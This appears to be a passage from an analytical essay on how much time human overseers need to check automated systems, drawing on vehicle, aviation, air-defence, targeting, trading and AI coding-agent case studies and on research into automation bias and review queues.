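No operator could have used that alert. The fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies was more than three times as long as the warning. But an operator watching the road would have had several seconds to act, and the NTSB judged that this would probably have been enough time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. The actual operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before impact.

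The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The operator had a real chance to prevent the death, but Uber's engineers had made that chance depend on uninterrupted attention, which is hard to sustain.

### Machines that step in for people

The Volvo that Uber had modified came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the original system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

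With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the machine oversees, which reverses the usual roles. The system typically warns the driver of an impending collision and brakes if the driver does not respond enough. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that a warning alone reduced the rate of front-to-rear crashes by 27%, and a warning with automatic braking reduced it by 50%. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%.

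The cars with and without each system may have differed in other ways, but the large gap suggests that many drivers who get a warning still don't respond in time or brake hard enough. An automatic braking system has almost no takeover time because it monitors the road throughout and can apply the brakes directly.

Automatic braking has weaknesses too. In a later study of crashes with pedestrians, Cicchino found a 27% reduction overall but no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night. The system can also wrongly override the driver by braking when nothing is there. In 2022, US regulators began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after hundreds of complaints of unexpected braking.

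In 2014, the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighter jets to protect pilots who become disoriented or pass out during hard turns. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. At about the last moment when it can still avoid the ground, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up hard. It intervenes this late because a fighter pilot may fly towards the ground on purpose, so earlier interventions would be a constant nuisance and could be dangerous in combat. Its designers gave avoiding collisions a lower priority than doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way.

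Waiting makes it much easier to tell which pilots need help. Suppose that, of 1,000 pilots in steep dives, 998 will pull up by themselves and two are unconscious. If the system intervened five seconds early, it would wrongly override almost all of the 998. By the last moment, nearly all of them will have pulled up, so most of those still diving need rescuing. The system can wait that long because it can start the recovery at once. A human overseer who needed three seconds to respond would have to decide earlier, when a normal dive and a fatal one might look the same.

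In Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn. An instructor in another jet saw the dive and repeatedly radioed the student to recover but could not control the student's aircraft, and the system pulled it up. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Such counts have no control group, but an unconscious pilot diving at high speed would almost certainly have died without the system.

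### Collision alerts in the air

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners selects a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft but usually leaves the pilot to fly it. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and first warns the crew if one poses a danger. If the danger continues, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

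The designers of TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, assumed that a pilot would begin to respond to an advisory within 5 seconds, and to any later change in it within 2.5 seconds. This leaves no time to discuss the advisory with an air traffic controller. Until 2003, however, international rules were not clear enough about what pilots should do if a controller's instruction conflicted with a TCAS advisory.

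On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller on duty at the workstations in Zurich was handling two of them, and maintenance had degraded the ground system that would normally have warned of the conflict. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger but couldn't reach Zurich by telephone. The German accident investigators established this sequence:

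| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 seconds | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 8 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

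The Boeing crew obeyed TCAS, while the Tupolev crew noticed that TCAS contradicted the controller and followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

The controller's instruction would probably have kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing had stayed level, and TCAS's instructions would have worked if both crews had followed them. The fatal collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller couldn't see what TCAS had told the crews, and the Boeing crew's report of their descent didn't reach him, so he wrongly overrode TCAS without knowing it had given any instructions.

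A similar conflict had almost caused a collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

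Like the 30-minute rule for nuclear plants, this rule sets a crossover point by agreement. The people who wrote it had months to consider a question that the Tupolev crew had to answer in seconds.

Even with a rule, pilots don't always respond as the designers assumed. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, examined radar data on how pilots near Boston responded to instructions to climb. Only 13% responded as promptly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and 24% moved the opposite way. Some of these pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe, but a pilot can easily look at the wrong aircraft, especially at night. Airbus has since offered an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre itself, which moves the pilot from in the loop to on the loop, watching and able to take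 over.

### Cars with no driver

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to take over. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is a comparison of a machine with people, so it can't settle whether a safety driver would make the cars safer still.

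The same article reports that several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a Californian freeway, and that one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most human drivers would have understood why the patrol cars were there. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so the injury-crash figure can't include these mistakes. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, and Waymo paused its freeway rides across the country.

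According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car can send remote staff a question about an unusual scene, such as a blocked road, and use the answer while continuing to drive itself. This works well for a car that has stopped in front of traffic cones, because waiting another half a minute does little harm. At 65 mph, though, a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds. A remote worker who needs that long to open the video and understand it can't help when somebody steps into the road.

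A freeway closure lies between these cases. The cones and police lights may be visible early enough for a remote worker to help, but only if the car detects that it needs help. If its software misclassifies the scene with high confidence, the car will keep driving.

An emergency that begins too suddenly for a person to intervene can later leave time for human oversight. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, and no remote worker could have reacted in time to prevent that. The car then stopped, but its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. If it had stayed where it was, a remote worker would have had time to look at the cameras.

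## Air and missile defence: human error in both directions

An emergency braking system only has to detect that something is in the way, but an air-defence crew also has to work out what an approaching object is and whose it is, often in about a minute. The crew may lose its ship by holding fire against a real missile, or kill the people in an airliner or a friendly jet by firing too readily. American crews have made both mistakes, in one case while their own computer was recording the correct data.

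### From detection to launch

An engagement begins when a radar detects an object. The radar tracks it for a few seconds to establish its speed and course, and the crew and the computer then try to identify it. They look at how it is flying and whether it is on a civilian air route, and they send it a radio query known as IFF, for "identification friend or foe". A friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. If there is no answer, the aircraft could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. Unless the weapon is in an automatic mode, someone with authority must then approve the shot before the launcher fires.

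Suppose a ship's radar first detects an object 20 km away, flying straight at the ship at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound. The object will arrive in about 67 seconds, but the crew has less time than that to act because an interceptor needs time to reach it. To destroy the object at least 5 km from the ship, the interceptor must reach it within 50 seconds of detection. An interceptor that averages 900 m/s takes 5.6 seconds to travel 5 km, so the crew must launch it within about 44 seconds of detection.

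In general, if R is the detection distance, v the object's speed, x the distance at which the interceptor must hit it and u the interceptor's speed, then:

available time = (R − x)/v − x/u

The equipment also uses some of this time. The last column of the table assumes that the radar needs 8 seconds to establish a track and the launcher needs 2 to respond.

| Object's speed | First seen at | Arrives after | Last useful launch | Left for a person |
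|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 40 km | 133 seconds | 111 seconds | 101 seconds |
| 300 m/s | 20 km | 67 seconds | 44 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 40 km | 44 seconds | 33 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 20 km | 22 seconds | 11 seconds | 1 second |

At 20 km, tripling the object's speed cuts the time a person has to decide from 34 seconds to about one second, because the radar, launcher and interceptor take as long as before.

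The curve of the Earth often limits the detection distance. A radar 10 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 3 metres above it from about 20 km away. Raising the radar to 20 metres extends this to about 26 km, which adds only 18 seconds of warning against the slower missile. A radar on an aircraft can detect it from much farther away.

A crew that wants time for a second shot must launch its first interceptor about ten seconds sooner, assuming it takes two seconds to see whether the first one hit. Against the slower missile at 20 km, that leaves a person about 24 seconds to decide.

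### Stark and Vincennes

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet flew towards the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Stark's radar tracked it for roughly ten minutes. The jet fired an Exocet missile from about 22 nautical miles away, leaving about two minutes before impact, and soon fired another. The crew asked the pilot by radio to identify himself but never fired. The missiles killed 37 sailors.

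Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that the ship could have defended itself. He blamed the captain and the officer directing its weapons. Iraqi jets often flew over the Gulf without attacking American warships, and the crew treated this one as harmless. They didn't recognise the launches, and learned of the first missile only when a lookout saw it seconds before it hit.

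More time would probably not have saved Stark, because the crew made little use of the ten minutes they had. Less human involvement might have saved the ship, which carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. The crew had left it on standby. Even in automatic mode it might have failed, because it stood at the back of the ship and the superstructure blocked its view ahead.

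After the attack, the navy put more emphasis on a captain's duty to act before an attacker fires. Crews who are readier to fire miss fewer attackers but fire at more harmless aircraft. In the earlier model of accumulating evidence, with d = 0.25, an operator who has 16 seconds and treats both errors as equally bad is right 84% of the time, missing 16% of attackers and firing at 16% of harmless aircraft. If commanders insist that the operator miss no more than 5% of attackers, they will fire at about 36% of harmless aircraft. With 36 seconds, the operator could meet the same demand while firing at about 9%.

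On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation compared the system's recordings with what the crew told the captain.

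| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Transponder | A military code linked to F-14 fighters | A civilian code |

The military code probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had kept the query aimed at the airport after the airliner had left.

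Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but waited until it was about half that distance away. While he waited, he received more wrong reports. Fogarty concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously made the data fit that expectation. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

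Aegis could have helped its operators by showing on its large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Instead, they had to compare successive height figures on a small display. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the display. Letting Aegis decide when to fire would have been riskier, because the crew had already labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy", and a computer acting on that label could also have shot it down.

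### When the machine misidentifies a friend

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had misidentified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working.

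The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time from detection to impact at ten seconds or less. The board thought if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

More time would therefore probably have helped, but the crew had reason to think that waiting would kill them. In automatic mode the battery would have fired at the same false missile, so less human involvement wouldn't have helped. A better remedy would have been to change Patriot's criteria before the war. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board concluded that they should have been much tighter, to match what Iraq was known to have.

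On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, a commander told crews to make their launchers ready but didn't order them to fire. One battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as its launchers were ready. The commander seems to have expected the battery to wait for a human to approve the launch, but in automatic mode a human could only stop it, with almost no time to do so.

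The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and credited it with success against all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. The board also found that crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system, and it called for more operator involvement and control. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, several million observations would produce several false missiles, compared with the nine real ones it engaged.

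On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken them for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. About a minute later, a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

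The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the problems that the navy's investigation found. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was failing intermittently, and the people on watch didn't know. Link 16, which shares aircraft positions, had been unreliable for weeks. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group.

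People also made mistakes. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown". Investigators judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available, and that the team had been unable to help the captain regain an accurate understanding of the situation. The navy removed the captain in January 2025.

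Looking at the same screen for longer might not have helped, because the IFF fault and the belief that everyone had landed would have remained. The crew and their commanders had had days to find the faults and warn the people on watch. An automated system missing the same information could have made the same identification. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

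Better oversight after the first launch might still have prevented the near miss with the second jet. Somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

In March 2026, US Central Command reported that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks. All six crew members ejected safely. Some press reports later attributed the shots to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, which would mean no automated battery was involved. Central Command didn't initially explain how the defenders had identified the jets or how long they had to decide, so the losses are poor evidence for or against human oversight.

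### How defensive weapons divide the work

A ship's Phalanx gun engages targets at a range of roughly 1.5 km, which a missile flying at 300 m/s covers in five seconds. Nobody can usefully approve each burst in that time. The crew decides beforehand whether to pre-authorise firing by putting the gun in automatic mode, and can then stop it with a hold-fire command.

This arrangement works best when everything flying fast towards the ship is hostile. During the Gulf War in 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile's radar. The gun fired at the cloud and hit Missouri, but injured nobody.

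The US Army uses a version of the same gun on land in its counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM), which protects bases by destroying incoming shells. The system can do this without human supervision, but according to Sparrow and Henschke, US doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

The operator's approval is more useful when helicopters and other friendly aircraft are over the base, as they often are. Suppose that when none are flying, one in 1,000 of the computer's proposals to fire is wrong. If blocking a right shot does as much harm as allowing a wrong one, the earlier crossover condition requires the operator to be 999 times as likely to stop a wrong shot as a right one. If friendly aircraft are landing and one proposal in 20 is wrong, the required ratio falls to 19. It falls further if shooting down a helicopter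 is worse than letting a shell land.

The operator can also prepare for this decision. Radar is better suited to identifying a mortar shell in a few seconds, but flight planners can tell the operator before any shell is fired whether a helicopter is due to cross the line of fire. A person can therefore be useful at much shorter decision times when answering a narrow question like this than when judging the whole engagement.

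Israel's Iron Dome intercepts short-range rockets. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, so that the battery doesn't use interceptors on those heading for open ground. People choose in advance which areas to protect, and in most public descriptions an operator authorises the launch. Residents of the Israeli towns closest to Gaza may get only about 15 seconds' warning, so the operator has little time to do more than confirm the computer's prediction or stop a launch because of a known friendly aircraft.

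How much harm these vetoes can do depends on what happens by default when nobody answers. If a C-RAM operator doesn't answer, a shell may hit the base, but many shells land without killing anyone, whereas a single missile that gets through because a ship's crew didn't answer may kill dozens. A navy can therefore sensibly choose automatic fire even when an army with the same few seconds to decide keeps a person in the loop.

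### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, but sets no minimum time for that judgement.

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review. One exemption covers systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in numbers too large for normal handling. An operator must supervise the system, and it may select and engage only materiel targets, meaning equipment such as missiles. A similar exemption covers systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.

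These systems still have to meet the directive's other rules, including realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. They must also keep each engagement within the time and area that the operator intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask for further input. An operator may not have time to respond during a saturation attack, so a designer who expects one needs to set those limits carefully beforehand.

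The directive's definition requires that the supervising operator be able to end engagements before they cause unacceptable damage, but this may be too late to prevent the first wrong shot. In the table's fastest case, the operator has one second before the last useful launch, but could still switch the system off before it fired at a second aircraft. In the Red Sea, almost five minutes passed without a hold-fire order, which suggests that this protection has some value.

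In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) mainly criticises the directive for covering the development of autonomous weapons in detail but providing little guidance on using them. Deveraux wants rules on who may use such a weapon, what training they need, what restrictions they must set and who answers for mistakes. Deveraux treats stopping an incoming missile as human–machine teamwork and a generally accepted necessity. The monograph's emphasis on decisions before activation fits the Patriot and Gettysburg cases, in which earlier choices about criteria, modes and repairs left the crews with much harder decisions.

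The directive's wording may have changed since 2023, because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update by 3 September. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks that a rapid update could pose to American and allied forces. He asked what would reduce those risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

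Congress has considered putting some of the policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the existing review process into law and require that people be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. It also urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for robust safeguards in the bill.

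Two other provisions in the draft could improve the evidence on oversight. One would require systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and the other would create a repository of failures and near misses. If the records included what the computer recommended before anyone intervened, investigators could estimate how the system would have performed without human intervention. Investigators now mostly reconstruct disasters and learn little about the occasions when an operator correctly stopped a shot.

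### Centaurs and minotaurs

Scharre uses C-RAM as a model for what he calls centaur warfighting, in which people direct machines. In Sparrow and Henschke's account of his case, machines are better at combining large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely. People are better at handling unexpected situations and making moral judgements. Scharre therefore expects a team of both to outperform either alone in most cases. He accepts that faster combat may require moving people from in the loop to on the loop.

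Sparrow and Henschke reply that in many future teams, an AI will direct the people. They call these teams minotaurs, after the mythical creature with a bull's head and a man's body. Part of their argument is that software can already choose routes, control air defences and set priorities among targets, but robots are bad at crossing mud, loading weapons and servicing engines. Amazon's warehouses already divide work this way, with algorithms that direct people to the goods they need to fetch.

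They also argue that armies will often have a moral duty to put machines in charge. As combat speeds up, they expect AI command to prevent friendly-fire incidents and help more soldiers survive. They reply to the objection that machines miss the context of a decision by arguing that context can make target selection easier. In a given battle, every enemy fighter aircraft may be a legitimate target, and existing AI can tell them from civilian objects.

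The Vincennes case supports part of this reply, because Aegis had correct data on the airliner's height and direction, which the crew got wrong. The Patriot and Gettysburg cases pose a problem for it. An AI could safely treat any approaching aircraft as hostile if it knew that every friendly jet had landed, but on Gettysburg the belief that they had all landed was false. Recognising the type of aircraft wouldn't settle whether it was hostile either, since allies and enemies can fly the same type.

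Scharre's argument has a similar weakness. A person can supply missing context only if they have information the machine lacks, such as a flight schedule or a radio call from the pilot. The Stark's crew had plenty of context about Iraqi jets, and it led them to ignore an attack. Whatever doctrine calls the arrangement, an operator who sees only the computer's classification and has 34 seconds to approve it is close to Sparrow and Henschke's minotaur.

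## Checking many machine decisions, one after another

An air-defence operator is short of time because a missile is approaching. Somebody checking insurance claims can be just as short of time when nothing urgent is happening, because there are too many claims. The average time for each one is:

time per case = reviewers × working time ÷ cases

Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 288,000 seconds between them. If they must check 14,400 cases, they have 20 seconds for each. If the machine's output doubles and nobody hires more reviewers, they have 10 seconds for each.

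The reviewer in the earlier worked example needed about 70 seconds to match the accuracy of a machine that errs 10% of the time. Giving all 14,400 cases that long would take 35 people. If only ten are available, they should leave most cases unchecked. On the example's curves, checking every case for 20 seconds would leave about 1,500 more decisions wrong than if nobody had checked, while spending two minutes on a random sixth of the cases would leave about 110 fewer wrong.

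Those curves describe someone who often overrules the machine when hurried. People with a long list to clear may be more likely to approve almost everything. Their reviews then do little direct harm, but they catch few errors and still take time.

### Queues

The formula for time per case assumes a steady flow of work. Real cases arrive in bunches, so some have to wait even when the reviewers can keep up on average.

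The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, which means many short reviews and a few long ones. Let S be the average review time and ρ the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. A new case finds L others ahead of it on average, so its average time in the system, W, is S for its own review plus L × S for the others. L also equals the arrival rate times W, and the arrival rate times S is ρ. Therefore W = S + ρW, which gives:

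W = S ÷ (1 − ρ)

| Share of time busy | Average time in the system if a review takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 seconds |
| 80% | 100 seconds |
| 90% | 200 seconds |
| 95% | 400 seconds |
| 99% | 33 minutes |

A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time therefore turns a 20-second review into an average delay of 200 seconds. The ten people with exactly 20 seconds per case would be busy 100% of the time, and with random arrivals their backlog would tend to keep growing. If ten reviewers are each busy 90% of the time but share one queue, the average time a case spends waiting and under review falls from 200 seconds to about 33.

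Queues also give reviewers a reason to hurry. A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time can cut the average delay from 400 seconds to about 124 by spending 18 seconds on each case instead of 20. A manager would see the shorter queue at once but might not notice any extra mistakes for months.

### AI advice under time pressure

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead a person to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Two papers disagree about how strong the evidence is that people accept more when they have less time. *Offloading Score* (2026), which measures how much people rely on AI in coding tasks, calls the evidence robust. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls it mixed and cites an experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

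In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave people logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI's advice was deliberately imperfect and scored 0.70 on average. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a timer showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Some received the AI's advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice.

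| Condition | Score | Seconds per puzzle | How often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no timer | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No advice, timer | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first, no timer | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first, timer | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, timer | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Time pressure clearly increased automation bias among people who saw the AI's advice first. It also reduced how much they improved on the AI, but they still scored 0.74, slightly better than the AI's 0.70. Hurried people working alone scored only 0.51.

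Participants varied widely around that average. Swaroop and colleagues split them in half by how often they followed poor advice. Under time pressure, only the half who followed it less scored significantly higher than the AI alone. How often people followed poor advice in the first ten minutes also predicted how often they did so in the last ten, so an organisation might be able to identify its better reviewers fairly quickly.

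In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working against a timer, they stayed fast without one. If reviewers do the same, those who work fast through a busy morning could stay fast in the afternoon, even when they have more time.

Time pressure can also make people rely less on an AI, depending on when it comes. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people estimate quantities and solve spatial problems, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. They separately varied the time before the first answer and the time for weighing the suggestion. Limiting the time before the first answer affected reliance differently depending on the task. With less time to weigh the suggestion, people were less likely to follow it and generally kept their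 first answers.

Hurried people may simply keep whichever answer they have first, the machine's or their own, which would explain the results of both experiments. Asking reviewers to answer before they see the machine's decision may therefore reduce automation bias, but it takes longer. In the timed groups of Swaroop and colleagues, it took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. At that rate, the same staff would review about a quarter fewer cases.

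Time pressure affects experts too. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI's help reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

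The study counted a case as automation bias when an expert had been on the right side of a 25% threshold, which matters for DNA testing, and moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But the average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Across all the images, the experts also moved closer to the AI's estimate when hurried. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to rule out a modest change in how often the bias occurs, or to be confident about the size of the errors.

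The advice also moved experts from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one in 29 cases, fewer than the 38 it moved the other way. The AI thus made estimates more accurate on average but slightly worsened the classification a doctor might act on.

People can trust a machine too little and still show automation bias. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer who behaves this way may overrule good decisions for weak reasons and barely check the ones the AI is confident about.

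### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published *‘Lavender’*, the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of an AI system that the Israeli army had reportedly used to identify suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. According to Abraham's sources, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war, and the army didn't require officers to check thoroughly why it had marked them. One source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

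The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It also denies using AI to identify terrorists and says that it reviews targets carefully before a strike, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without records of how long officers took and how many targets they rejected.

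If the sources are right, the 20 seconds did not come from a physical deadline like an interceptor's. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which ten people could finish in three days. At 20 minutes each, ten people would need about five months, or a hundred people about two weeks. Commanders in a war may feel they can't wait that long, but they partly choose their staffing and how many targets they want.

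Spending ten times as long on the reported check would have caught hardly any more errors. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that the system has wrongly marked a woman, but not that it has confused one man with another. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, the investigation reported an error rate of 10%, which would mean about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. One of Abraham's sources, whom Common Dreams identifies as B., said that officers made further checks at first, before they came to rely on the system.

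### The Citigroup order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the amount into the field for the number of units instead of the value, which created an order for $444 billion. Software is supposed to catch this kind of mistake, but Citigroup's software left much of the decision to the same trader.

The order system listed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, which showed only 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader overrode all the rest, which were soft blocks. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives 08:56 as the time of both the pop-up and the order, so the trader seems to have spent less than a minute on the warnings, or under a tenth of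 a second on each.

Reading them all at five seconds each would have taken about an hour, so giving traders more time with the same list wouldn't be practical. A shorter message might have helped, but this isn't certain, because the trader clicked "OK" on a second window that showed the total value of the remaining order. That total was about $196 billion after the hard blocks had removed $248 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

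Other staff could have noticed the mistake too. A team covering for absent colleagues didn't react to 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts it received, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader found the mistake and cancelled at 09:10, after 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which led to a loss of $48 million, and several European share indices had briefly dropped. The loss could have been far larger, but the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, and automatic controls had suspended orders worth another $163 billion. The slow selling gave the trader time to correct an error that the warnings had failed to prevent.

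A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the order at once, without using any human time. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a person's behalf. Many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, so the person sometimes has to decide whether to grant it hundreds of times a day.

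Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, almost always approve its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and by August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to understand, and rejecting a bad one can save a lot of work.

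*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, including 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the agents' output.

Developers who knew about the risks did not seem to review more carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the figures may not hold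 for developers in general.

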